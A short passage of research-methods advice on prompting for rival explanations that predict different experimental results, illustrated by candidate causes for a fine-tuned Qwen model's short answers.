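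Prompts for rival explanations are most useful once researchers have found a pattern and want to know its cause. The prompt should ask for explanations that predict different results in the same experiment. For example, "the training examples were short" and "the training examples were risky" are two such explanations for the Qwen copy's short answers. "The training changed its style" would fit any result, so adding it gives the researchers nothing new to test.
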